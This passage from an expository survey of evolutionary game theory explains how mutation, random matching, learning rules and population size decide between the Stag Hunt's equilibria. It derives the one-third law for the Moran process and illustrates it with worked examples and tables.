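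Kolstad (2005), in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, pointed out that this result depends on players attending to what they would lose by a mistake, not on the effort of taking care. Bergin and Lipman's stag hunters attend instead to how much they are earning. A player who earns 5 from hunting stag may experiment rarely because he is satisfied, or make mistakes often because taking a hare lowers his payoff by only 2. Mathematics can't determine which account is right, because that depends on how people behave.

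### Copying the strategy that did best

When each player's payoff is the average over all possible partners, two stag hunters among ten earn only 5/9 each. If everyone instead hunts once before comparing payoffs, those two may be paired with each other and earn 5 each. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, showed that such chance pairings can change the long-run outcome from the risk-dominant equilibrium to the payoff-dominant one.

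In one model, players form random pairs and play the game. They then compare the average payoff that each strategy actually earned and adopt the strategy with the higher average. Mutations occasionally change a player's strategy.

When h = 3, a single stag hunter among hare hunters earns 0, so nobody copies him. If there are two stag hunters and they meet, Stag's average payoff is 5, against 3 for Hare, so everyone switches to Stag. A population of any size therefore needs two mutations to leave all-Hare.

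Leaving all-Stag takes more. Suppose that m hunters switch to Hare and, in the best case for Hare, each has a stag hunter as his partner. Then m of the remaining N − m stag hunters earn 0, and the average for Stag is

5(N − 2m)/(N − m).

This is below 3 only if m exceeds 2N/7, so three of ten hunters must switch, or 29 of a hundred. All-Stag is therefore the only stochastically stable state for any even N of at least 8. The same argument works for every h below 5 once the population is large enough, because the number of mutations needed to leave all-Stag grows with N, while the number needed to leave all-Hare stays at two.

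The population also leaves all-Hare quickly. With ten hunters, there are 45 possible pairs of mutants, and any two mutants meet with probability 1/9, so the chance of leaving all-Hare in one period is about 5ε², where ε is the mutation rate. If ε is 0.01, the average wait is about 2,000 periods. If payoffs were averaged over all possible partners, the wait would be about 860 billion periods.

Miękisz (2005), in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, showed that very small populations are an exception. When one hunter deserts all-Stag, his partner earns 0, which reduces the average for Stag to 5(N − 2)/(N − 1). If this is less than h, a single mutation is enough to leave all-Stag, and all-Hare wins. The condition is

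N < (10 − h)/(5 − h).

In another case of Schaffer's spite, the condition holds only for a population of two when h = 3, but for up to ten hunters when h = 4.5 and up to 50 when h = 4.9.

### Which limit comes first

Robson and Vega-Redondo's result also holds if players play any finite number of rounds, in new pairs each time, before comparing average payoffs. With infinitely many rounds, every average equals its expected value, and the model becomes that of Kandori, Mailath and Rob. It then selects the other equilibrium, which seems odd when even a million rounds would not change the result.

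The chance that two stag hunters among ten average more than 3 shows how this happens:

| Rounds before each comparison | Chance that Stag's average exceeds 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 70 million |

The chance falls quickly but never reaches zero, and it does not depend on the mutation rate. If mutations are rare enough, two extremely lucky mutants are still more likely than three or four simultaneous mutants in the other direction. With 20 rounds, that requires a mutation rate below about two in a million. At a rate of 0.01, all-Hare is much more likely.

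Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009) proved the general version in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*. For almost all payoffs, if the mutation rate stays fixed while the number of rounds grows, the long-run distribution approaches that of Kandori, Mailath and Rob. If the mutation rate goes to zero first, Robson and Vega-Redondo's result holds for any number of rounds. Ellison and colleagues concluded that which limit is more relevant depends on the mutation rate and the number of rounds in a given case.

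They also found that the conflict disappears if players respond gradually to payoff differences. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, a tiny difference in average payoffs makes everyone switch, and the strategy with the lower average gains players only through mutation. If players are only somewhat more likely to copy the better strategy, a single mutant of either type has some chance of spreading. Every move between the equilibria can then begin with one mutation, so making mutations rarer no longer favours one direction. Small chance variations in pairing have only a small effect on the outcome, whichever limit is taken first.

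A large population can also remove the luck. Miękisz let only one hunter revise his strategy at a time, with a probability ε of choosing the strategy that had just earned less. He proved that if ε is low but fixed, nearly everyone plays Hare nearly all the time once the population is large enough. If the population size is fixed and ε goes to zero, selection favours all-Stag instead, as Robson and Vega-Redondo found.

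Suppose 30 per cent of the population hunt stag and h = 3. The next hunter to revise may choose Stag because the latest pairing happened to favour it, or by mistake. With three stag hunters among ten, the pairing favours Stag one time in three, far more often than a hunter makes a mistake at ε = 0.01. With 30 among 100, it favours Stag about one time in 3,000, so mistakes are more common. In larger populations such pairings are rarer still, so the population has to reach the invasion barrier almost entirely through mistakes, and it needs more of them from all-Hare than from all-Stag.

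The speed of adjustment affects selection in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, although it does not in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's. If everyone revises at once, a single lucky pairing can lead the whole population to switch to Stag. Miękisz found that selection then favours all-Stag at low mutation rates, even in large populations. If hunters revise one at a time, each lucky pairing adds only one Stag hunter before new pairs form. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result is therefore most convincing for small groups, or for groups whose members all respond at once to the same published averages.

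### Learners who muddle through

In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, it usually takes several simultaneous mutations to start a move to the other equilibrium. In Binmore and Samuelson's *Muddling Through* (working paper 1994, published 1997), one is enough. Their players often fail to choose the better strategy even when no mutation occurs, so ordinary learning can carry the population out of a basin of attraction.

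From time to time, a player compares his recent payoff with a fixed aspiration level. His payoff is the average he would expect in the current population, plus a random shock. If it falls below his aspiration level, he abandons his strategy and copies that of another randomly chosen member of the population. With a small mutation probability, he instead adopts the opposite of the strategy he meant to copy. A hare hunter with bad luck may therefore abandon a strategy with a good average payoff and copy one of the few stag hunters.

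This makes the move between equilibria much faster. In one example with 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.001, the risk-dominant strategy becomes the better reply once 33 of a player's opponents use it. The expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model and about 3 × 10⁵ in Binmore and Samuelson's. When mutations are very rare, halving their rate roughly doubles the wait in Binmore and Samuelson's model but multiplies it by more than 8 billion in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's.

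The noise also affects which equilibrium wins. Let g(u) be the probability that a player with an average payoff of u abandons his strategy when he reconsiders it. In a large population with rare mutations, the time spent with one more stag hunter, relative to the time spent with the present number, is approximately g(h)/g(5x). This is the rate at which hare hunters give up divided by the rate at which stag hunters do. Multiplying these ratios across all states compares all-Stag with all-Hare. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and all-Stag wins if

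ln g(h) > ∫₀¹ ln g(5x) dx.

Suppose that h = 3 and that a hunter's probability of giving up falls linearly with earnings, from 100 per cent at 0 to 2 per cent at 5. A hare hunter then gives up with probability 0.412. The left side is −0.887 and the right side is −0.920, so all-Stag wins even though Hare is risk-dominant. If the probability at 5 is 10 per cent instead, the left side is −0.777 and the right side is −0.744, so all-Hare wins. The outcome changes when that probability is about 5 per cent.

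Binmore and Samuelson explained the difference by comparing escape from a basin of attraction to swimming upstream. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, a group of simultaneous mutants jumps across the whole basin, so only its width matters. Muddlers have to cross it one step at a time against selection, so the strength of selection matters too. In the 2 per cent case, hare hunters near all-Stag are about 20 times as likely to give up their strategy as stag hunters. Near all-Hare, stag hunters are only 2.4 times as likely to give up theirs as hare hunters. Selection near all-Stag is strong enough to make that state harder to leave, even though its basin is narrower.

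The payoff-dominant equilibrium does not always benefit in this way. If it is also risk-dominant, it is selected whenever the distribution of the shocks meets a mild condition. If it is not, the result depends on how payoffs affect players' decisions to give up a strategy. Binmore and Samuelson proved that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected when the players in their model become nearly perfect at choosing the better reply. It is also selected when players usually change strategy for reasons unrelated to the game, provided that the rule translating payoffs into decisions preserves which strategy is risk-dominant. In this second case, a high background rate of switching applies to everyone, so the difference between a 2 per cent and a 10 per cent probability of giving up has little effect.

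They then asked which aspiration levels would survive if more successful learning rules spread. When shocks have a bell-shaped distribution, players with lower aspirations earn more because they are less likely to abandon the better strategy after bad luck. Under some conditions, the surviving rules lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but in other cases the result still differs from that of Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model.

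### Few games between updates

*The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2005) found that, under another updating rule, Stag does worse when only a few games are played between updates. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result might suggest the opposite. In the 2005 model, s randomly chosen pairs play, one after another. One individual then reproduces with a probability proportional to its total payoff from those games, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. All payoffs return to zero before the next s games. There is no mutation, so the question is whether a population that starts with a given number of stag hunters ends at all-Stag or all-Hare.

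The case s = 1 is easy to work out. Only the two hunters who have just played have any payoff, so one of them must reproduce. If both hunt stag, a stag hunter reproduces, and if both hunt hare, a hare hunter does. The size of their payoffs makes no difference, because nobody else has earned anything. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter has 0 and the hare hunter h, so the hare hunter always reproduces. With n stag hunters, the chance of losing one, divided by the chance of gaining one, is

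(N + n − 1)/(n − 1).

This ratio is above 2 for every mixed population. It doesn't contain h, so hare hunters have the same advantage whether a hare is worth 1 or 3. Even if 99 of 100 hunters play Stag, the single hare hunter's strategy takes over about half the time.

With more games between updates, more players have earned a payoff, and the payoffs for matching strategies begin to affect the result. Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca (2005) simulated a Stag Hunt with a barrier of one half in *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*. With 100 players and one game per update, the population ended at all-Hare unless nearly everyone started with Stag. With 1,000 players, it reached all-Hare from every mixed starting point they tried. Unlike the luck in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, this effect does not fade as the population grows.

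One possible objection is that only the few individuals who have just played can reproduce, which makes the effective population tiny. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006), in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, tested this by giving every individual some fitness from outside the game. When the game and these other sources contributed about equally to fitness, Hare's basin was still larger than with many games per update, though the difference was smaller. In their Stag Hunt with 100 players, the usual boundary between the basins returned at about 100 games per update. In their later review, *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), they note that people learning socially may update their behaviour after very few encounters.

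The two results differ because the rules use payoffs from the same games differently. Robson and Vega-Redondo's players compare each strategy's average payoff. If two stag hunters happen to be matched, everyone sees a payoff of 5, which no hare hunter can match. In Roca and colleagues' model with s = 1, the same pair produces one offspring, as a pair of hare hunters would, so the outcome depends on mixed pairs, in which Hare always wins.

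### When rivals hunt together

An individual deciding whether to copy a hunter may also be playing the game with him. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, studied how much this overlap matters. Each individual has k partners. In the usual model, two individuals whose payoffs are compared draw their partners separately. In the alternative, the two always play each other and draw only their other k − 1 partners at random.

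When a stag hunter and a hare hunter compare payoffs under the alternative rule, the stag hunter has certainly had one failed hunt. His average is 5x(k − 1)/k, while the hare hunter still gets h. In an infinite population, the invasion barrier therefore rises from h/5 to

k/(k − 1) × h/5.

With four partners, the barrier rises from 0.2 to 0.27 for h = 1, from 0.4 to 0.53 for h = 2, and from 0.6 to 0.8 for h = 3. For h = 2, the increase gives all-Hare the larger basin. For h = 4, the barrier rises above 1, and Stag loses its basin altogether. The effect shrinks towards zero as the number of partners, k, grows. Such overlap between the people someone interacts with and the people they copy is common on networks.

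Hauert and Miękisz also examined finite populations with random partners and rare mistakes, in which the better-paid of two individuals normally passes on his strategy. The chance of a lucky draw resembles that in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, but here a hunter has several partners and competes as an individual. If there are only two stag hunters, each can meet at most one other, so with four partners his best possible average is 5/4. That beats a hare worth 1 but not one worth 2 or 3. The same reasoning, applied to both equilibria, gives the number of mutants needed before luck alone can take over:

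| Value of a hare, h | Stag hunters needed to leave all-Hare | Hare hunters needed to leave all-Stag | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | all-Stag |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | both |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | all-Hare |

These counts are the same whether or not rivals hunt together. However, in simulations with h = 2, 100 individuals and a mistake rate of 0.001, populations whose rivals had separate partners spent nearly all their time at all-Stag, because the lucky draws needed to leave all-Hare are more likely than those needed to leave all-Stag. When rivals always played each other, the populations split their time equally between the two equilibria.

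## When one stag hunter can take over: the one-third law, 2004–2007

In Binmore and Samuelson's model, a single mistake can start a move from all-Hare to all-Stag. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) compared a single mutant's chance of taking over with that of a mutant whose strategy doesn't affect its success.

They found that in large populations where payoffs only slightly affect reproduction, selection favours the takeover if the invasion barrier x* is below one third. Risk dominance requires only that x* be below one half. In the running example, selection therefore favours a lone stag hunter's takeover for h = 1 but not for h = 2, although Stag is payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in both games.

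### The Moran process

Nowak and colleagues used the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958 to study the spread of genes. The population always has N individuals, and each step consists of one birth and one death:

- One individual reproduces. Each individual's chance of being the one is proportional to its fitness.
- The offspring has its parent's strategy and replaces a random member of the population, possibly the parent.

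The same step can also describe imitation. A random person gives up his strategy and copies somebody, more often somebody who is doing well.

Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is again the strength of selection, between 0 and 1. In the replicator equation, w affected only the speed of change, but here it also affects the outcome because it determines how much payoffs matter relative to luck.

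Payoffs are averages over all possible partners, as in Schaffer's model. With z stag hunters in the population, the fitnesses are

- f(z) = 1 − w + 5w(z − 1)/(N − 1) for Stag,
- g = 1 − w + wh for Hare.

The number of stag hunters rises by one if a stag hunter reproduces and his offspring replaces a hare hunter. It falls by one if the reverse happens. The probabilities are

- zf(z)/[zf(z) + (N − z)g] × (N − z)/N for a rise,
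- (N − z)g/[zf(z) + (N − z)g] × z/N for a fall.

The probability of a fall divided by the probability of a rise simplifies to g/f(z), so a fall is more likely than a rise exactly when hare hunters are fitter. In all other steps, the offspring replaces someone with the same strategy, and nothing changes.

No further mutations occur after the first, so the population ends at all-Stag or all-Hare.

### The chance of taking over

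Let φ(z) be the chance that Stag takes over when there are z stag hunters. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. For any number in between, the next change is a rise with probability f(z)/[f(z) + g] and a fall with probability g/[f(z) + g], so

φ(z) = [f(z)φ(z + 1) + gφ(z − 1)]/[f(z) + g].

Rearranging this gives

φ(z + 1) − φ(z) = [g/f(z)] × [φ(z) − φ(z − 1)].

Each additional stag hunter thus adds g/f(z) times as much to the chance of a takeover as the one before. The first adds φ(1) − φ(0), which is the fixation probability ρ of a single mutant. Writing r₁ for g/f(1), r₂ for g/f(2) and so on, the next hunters add ρr₁, ρr₁r₂, ρr₁r₂r₃ and so on. Together the N hunters must raise the chance from 0 to 1, and therefore

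ρ = 1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃ + …),

where the last product contains all N − 1 ratios. This result is exact for any strength of selection. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in the review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive it for every process in which the number of mutants changes by at most one at a time. In the general formula, each ratio is the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise.

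If the two strategies are equally fit in every state, all N terms in the denominator equal 1, and the formula gives the neutral benchmark of 1/N. Nowak and colleagues define selection as favouring a takeover if ρ is greater than 1/N.

### Five hunters, step by step

Suppose that there are five hunters, w = 0.1 and h = 1. A neutral mutant would take over with probability 0.2. For a stag hunter, the calculation runs as follows:

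| Stag hunters | Stag's payoff | Stag's fitness | Hare's fitness | Hare's fitness ÷ Stag's | Product of the ratios so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 1 | 1.111 | 1.111 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.025 | 1 | 0.976 | 1.084 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.150 | 1 | 0.870 | 0.943 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 1.275 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.739 |

The products in the last column add up to 3.877. Adding 1 gives 4.877, and ρ = 1/4.877, or about 0.205.

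The lone stag hunter starts at a disadvantage. The next change in the population removes his strategy with probability 1/1.9, or 53 per cent. If he gets a companion, Stag becomes slightly fitter than Hare, and its advantage grows with each additional stag hunter. In this example the later advantages just outweigh the initial disadvantage.

For h = 2 and h = 3, hare hunters are fitter, and Stag's chances are lower. The chance that one hare hunter takes over a population of stag hunters follows from the same table, because it equals Stag's ρ multiplied by the last product:

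| Value of a hare, h | One stag hunter among hare hunters | One hare hunter among stag hunters | Neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.184 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.217 | 0.2 |

For h = 2, selection makes a single mutant of either strategy less likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population playing the other.

### From the exact formula to one third

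Because it is hard to tell from the exact formula which games favour Stag, Nowak and colleagues derived a simpler condition by letting w become very small. The ratio g/f(z) is then approximately 1 − w × A(z), where A(z) is Stag's payoff minus Hare's when there are z stag hunters. The product of several such ratios is approximately 1 minus w times the sum of the corresponding A(z) values.

The products in the formula overlap. The advantage with one stag hunter enters all N − 1 of them, the advantage with two enters N − 2, and the advantage with N − 1 enters only the last. Adding everything up gives

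Nρ ≈ 1 + (w/N) × [(N − 1)A(1) + (N − 2)A(2) + … + A(N − 1)].

If the bracket is positive, Nρ is above 1 and selection favours Stag.

With five hunters, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. For h = 1, Stag's advantages are −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, and the weighted sum is −4 + 0.75 + 3 + 2.75 = 2.5. The approximation gives ρ = 0.21, close to the exact 0.205. It gives 0.17 for h = 2 and 0.13 for h = 3. The h = 3 value is less accurate because the payoff differences are larger and w = 0.1 is not especially small.

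In a large population, the weight N − z is proportional to 1 − x, where x is the share of Stag players. The sum becomes an integral, and the condition for the running example is

∫₀¹ (1 − x)(5x − h) dx = 5/6 − h/2 > 0.

Selection therefore favours a single stag hunter if h is below 5/3, or about 1.67. For general payoffs, the integral is (a − c)/6 + (b − d)/3, and the condition becomes

a + 2b > c + 2d.

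This is equivalent to x* < 1/3, and is known as the one-third law.

The factor 1 − x makes the law differ from risk dominance. If every share of Stag players counted equally, the integral of 5x − h would be 2.5 − h, and the threshold would be h = 2.5, as in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model. But a single mutant's takeover must start in states where Stag is rare, and most attempts never get much further. A disadvantage in those states therefore lowers the chance of takeover more than an equal advantage later raises it.

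Nowak and colleagues also give the condition for a finite population with small w:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

In the running example this reduces to h < 5(N − 2)/(3(N − 1)). With five hunters, selection can favour Stag only if a hare is worth less than 1.25. This limit rises with N, so for a given hare value the population needs a minimum size before selection can favour Stag.

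The law also limits how large N can be for a given w, because weak selection here requires N × w to be small, not just w. If w stays fixed while N grows, the fixation probability of a lone stag hunter falls to zero exponentially fast, as Antal and Scheuring (2006) showed in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*. A neutral mutant's probability, 1/N, falls much more slowly. The law therefore describes large populations in which w is far smaller than 1/N. Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, call this regime quasi-neutral and show that a different critical frequency replaces one third when selection is stronger.

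Applying the law to both strategies divides Stag Hunts into three ranges, which Traulsen and Hauert set out for general payoffs. In the running example, with a large population and weak selection, they are as follows:

| Invasion barrier, x* | Value of a hare, h | One stag hunter among hare hunters | One hare hunter among stag hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Below 1.67 | Better than neutral | Worse than neutral |
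| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.67 to 3.33 | Worse than neutral | Worse than neutral |
| Above 2/3 | Above 3.33 | Worse than neutral | Better than neutral |

The games with h = 2 and h = 3 both fall in the middle range, where selection protects whichever strategy is already common, though not equally well. Comparing the two fixation probabilities with each other, rather than with 1/N, gives a threshold of one half again. This threshold matters for the strategies' long-run shares when mutations keep occurring.

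### Whom the mutants meet

The derivation proves the law but does not give an intuitive reason why the threshold is one third. In *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) explained it by counting encounters during an invasion attempt, from the mutant's appearance until its strategy disappears or takes over.

Ohtsuki and colleagues began with a neutral mutant. On average, the population spends N/j steps with j mutants, so it spends most of its time with very few. But in many of these steps a resident's offspring replaces another resident, so a difference in fitness would not affect the population's composition. They therefore counted only the steps in which the number of mutants changes. On average, 2(N − j)/N such steps occur while the population has j mutants.

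For five hunters, that makes 1.6 steps with one stag hunter, 1.2 with two, 0.8 with three and 0.4 with four. These numbers are in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same as the weights in the derivation. A stag hunter has no Stag partners available in the first state, one in the second, two in the third and three in the fourth. The weighted average is

(4 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3)/10 = 1.

Over the whole attempt, therefore, a stag hunter's four possible partners are on average one other stag hunter and three hare hunters. His average payoff is 5/4, or 1.25. In a group of five, selection stops favouring Stag when a hare is worth this much.

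As the population grows, the share of stag hunters among the partners rises from one quarter to one third, so both types meet hare hunters twice as often as stag hunters. Over the attempted takeover, Stag players earn an average of (a + 2b)/3 and Hare players earn (c + 2d)/3. The one-third law requires Stag's average to be higher. Under weak selection, payoffs slightly affect reproduction but, to a first approximation, don't change the number of steps spent in each state, so Ohtsuki and colleagues could use encounters from the neutral process.

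Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, also derived the one-third law by following ancestry backwards in time. Suppose we trace three lines of descent, those of a stag hunter, his partner, and a hare hunter whom his offspring might replace, back to the moment when the first stag hunter appeared. By then, the partner's line may have joined the stag hunter's, the hare hunter's, or neither. Averaged over all the times at which the first stag hunter could have appeared, these three cases are equally likely in a large neutral population. The partner descends from the first stag hunter only in the first case, so he hunts stag one third of the time.

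Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that economists had already extended risk dominance from even odds to other probabilities. In the economists' terms, the one-third law requires Stag to be "1/3-dominant", meaning that it is the better choice against an opponent who plays Stag with any probability above one third. At a probability of exactly one third, Stag's expected payoff is 5/3, so Stag meets this condition if a hare is worth 1 but not if it is worth 2.

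### Better than neutral, but still unlikely

Selection favours the takeover only slightly in the group of five with h = 1. The lone stag hunter's strategy still disappears about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a neutral mutant. Its chance of taking over is the same as that of a mutant that is always about 1.3 per cent fitter than the rest, however many copies of it there are. In this sense the takeover as a whole has a selective advantage, even though the stag hunter starts out 10 per cent less fit than everyone else.

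In larger populations, any single mutant is unlikely to take over. With 100 hunters and w = 0.001, a neutral mutant takes over 1 per cent of the time, while a stag hunter does so about 1.03 per cent of the time for h = 1, 0.98 per cent for h = 2 and 0.94 per cent for h = 3. If stag hunters keep appearing one at a time in a population of hare hunters, an average of about 97 are needed before one takes over for h = 1, and about 107 for h = 3. The law correctly distinguishes these games, but when selection is this weak, the outcome depends mostly on chance.

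Such differences would be very hard to observe directly, because an experimenter would need to watch some 400,000 invasions to tell 1.03 per cent from 1 per cent with reasonable confidence. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest that a biologist could instead apply the law by setting up one large population, with a third of its members carrying the new trait, and measuring which type does better. The result predicts whether ρ is above or below 1/N, provided that selection is weak and payoffs change linearly with the mutants' share.

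### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

Nowak and colleagues studied how cooperation starts in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone cooperator in a population of defectors has nobody to cooperate with. Earlier theorists had concluded that several cooperators must arise at once, or in a cluster, to get past the invasion barrier.

The strategy that Nowak and colleagues studied was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies its partner's previous move. Its rival always defects. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Over an average of n rounds, the total payoffs are these:

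| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | a = 3n | b = n − 1 |
| **Always defect** | c = n + 4 | d = n |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. When tit-for-tat meets a constant defector, it gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 5. Both get 1 in each later round.

These payoffs form a Stag Hunt if n is above 2, with tit-for-tat in the role of Stag. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 compared with them, however long the game lasts. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players loses 2n − 4, which grows with every extra round. The invasion barrier is therefore

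x* = 1/(2n − 3).

The threshold share of tit-for-tat players is one half for an average of 2.5 rounds, one third for 3, one seventh for 5 and one seventeenth for 10. By the one-third law, selection favours a single tit-for-tat player in a large population if the game lasts more than three rounds on average. In a population of four, Nowak and colleagues' finite-population condition requires an average of more than 6.75 rounds.

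The effect can be large when games are long. With ten players, ten rounds and w = 0.1, the exact formula gives one tit-for-tat player a probability of 0.152 of taking over a population of defectors, compared with 0.1 for a neutral mutant. One defector takes over a population of tit-for-tat players with a probability of only 0.019. Antal and Scheuring note that in populations of a suitable size, tit-for-tat's chance of taking over can reach four or five times the neutral value. They also found that a successful takeover is then fast.

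The same method applies to Skyrms's repeated game. Trigger and tit-for-tat behave identically when they can meet only their own kind and constant defectors. With Skyrms's payoffs the barrier is 1/(n − 1), so the game must last more than four rounds on average. The chance of another round must therefore exceed three quarters, compared with two thirds for risk dominance.

Nowak and colleagues concluded that selection can favour the replacement of defectors by a reciprocal strategy that starts with one individual, without any other mechanism. In the theory of infinite populations, a single tit-for-tat player could never succeed. However, the calculation includes only two strategies. Players who always cooperate would earn exactly as much among tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat does, so they could spread by chance, and constant defectors could then exploit them. The one-third law describes how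 cooperation can arise in this game, but whether it lasts depends on which other strategies can appear.

### Other ways of reproducing and copying

The one-third law was derived for the Moran process, in which one individual is born and one dies at a time. Imhof and Nowak found in 2006 that it also holds in the Wright–Fisher process, the other standard model of population genetics. There the whole population reproduces at once, and each of the N members of the next generation gets a parent at random, with chances proportional to fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues explained that the law still holds because every state has twice as many effective steps as in the Moran process, so the proportions between states are the same.

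People who learn from each other may compare payoffs instead. In a pairwise comparison process, a random individual looks at another and copies him with a probability that depends on the difference between their payoffs. In a common version, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is the other's payoff minus one's own and β is the strength of selection. The exact formula for ρ still applies, with e^(−βA(z)) as the ratio for each state. For five hunters and β = 0.1, it gives

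| Value of a hare, h | Moran process, w = 0.1 | Pairwise comparison, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.139 |

Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, showed that the one-third law holds for any pairwise comparison rule in which people with equal payoffs sometimes copy each other and a small payoff difference changes the probability of copying in proportion to its size. It also holds for any Moran process in which a small increase in payoff raises fitness proportionally. A steeper response has the same effect as a larger w or β, so it does not change the threshold when selection is weak.

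The most general result that Wu and colleagues describe is from 2007, when Lessard and Ladret proved the law for every process whose ancestry follows Kingman's coalescent. This is the standard model of family trees in large populations, where lines of descent join two at a time and every pair is equally likely to be the next. The three cases in the family-tree argument were equally likely because of these properties. These properties fail if a single parent can supply a large part of the next generation, because many lines then join at once.

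Wu and colleagues also constructed exceptions to the one-third law. If the probability of copying depends on the cube of the payoff difference, people almost ignore small differences but respond to large ones. Under weak selection, the cube of Stag's advantage in each state is then weighted by 1 − x. In the running example, Stag's greatest advantage, 5 − h, exceeds Hare's greatest advantage, h, whenever h is below 2.5. Cubing magnifies that gap and raises the threshold for x* in a large population from 0.333 to about 0.377. When h is 1.8, a single stag hunter is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, though the one-third law predicts that he is less likely to. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) shows that the inequality can even reverse if the rule that turns payoffs into success makes a small payoff advantage harmful.

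The one-third threshold also depends on how strategies are inherited. The models so far assume that an offspring copies one parent's strategy. But many animals carry two copies of each gene, and a gene for hunting stag might be dominant, so that one copy is enough, or recessive, so that an animal needs two. Hashimoto and Aihara found in 2009 that the threshold becomes two fifths for a dominant gene and three tenths for a recessive one, and Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2018) explain why in *Fixation probabilities and hitting times for low levels of frequency-dependent selection*. In the running example, a hare must be worth less than 2 if the gene is dominant and less than 1.5 if it is recessive. A dominant gene spreads more easily while it is rare because nearly every copy produces a stag hunter, so partners are easier to find.

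Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger also extended the law to invasions by groups. If stag hunters start with a share x of a large population, a neutral strategy with the same start would take over with probability x. Weak selection raises Stag's chance above that if

x* < (1 + x)/3.

For h = 2, a lone stag hunter is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. A group of stag hunters has better than neutral chances if it starts with more than 20 per cent of the population. This is well below the invasion barrier of 40 per cent, so selection can favour the takeover even while it opposes the group's first gains. For h = 3, the barrier is 60 per cent, but the group must start with more than 80 per cent to beat a neutral strategy's chances. At 70 per cent, Stag earns more than Hare but is still less likely to take over than a neutral strategy, because bad luck can carry the population below the barrier,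 where selection works against Stag but not against a neutral strategy.

All these results assume a population of constant size. In simulations of growing populations, *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found that stronger selection can raise a mutant's chance of taking over even when x* is one third or more. The one-third threshold applies when hunters meet in pairs, and each larger group size has its own threshold. In *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution*, Lessard found that these thresholds also hold across a similarly wide class of models.

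## How population size changes the outcome, 2004 to the present

The one-third law applies to large populations in which payoffs barely affect reproduction. In smaller populations, or under stronger selection, population size can determine whether selection favours Stag, and the outcome can change several times as the population grows.

### Four answers from one game

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example of this, a Stag Hunt with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, which has an invasion barrier of 2/9. The paper uses the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff (w = 1).

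For each strategy, Taylor and colleagues asked whether a lone mutant earns more than the residents, and whether it is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over. The four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible combinations, and they proved that eight cannot occur. For example, selection cannot favour both takeovers if a lone mutant of either type earns less than the residents. An infinite population has only three scenarios: one strategy always does better, the two coexist, or each is stable once it is common.

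In their Stag Hunt, they reported four ranges of population size:

| Number of hunters | One stag hunter among hare hunters | One hare hunter among stag hunters | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Worse than neutral | Better than neutral | favours Hare |
| 4 to 9 | Worse than neutral | Worse than neutral | opposes change |
| 10 to 76 | Better than neutral | Worse than neutral | favours Stag |
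| 77 or more | Worse than neutral | Worse than neutral | opposes change |

Taylor and colleagues took these ranges from graphs, and the exact formula for ρ moves two of the boundaries slightly. Stag's chance rises above the neutral value at 8 hunters and falls below it again at about 74. Multiplying ρ by N compares it with a neutral mutant's chance, for which Nρ = 1:

| Number of hunters | Nρ for one stag hunter | Nρ for one hare hunter |
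|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| 70 | 1.02 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.84 | below 0.001 |

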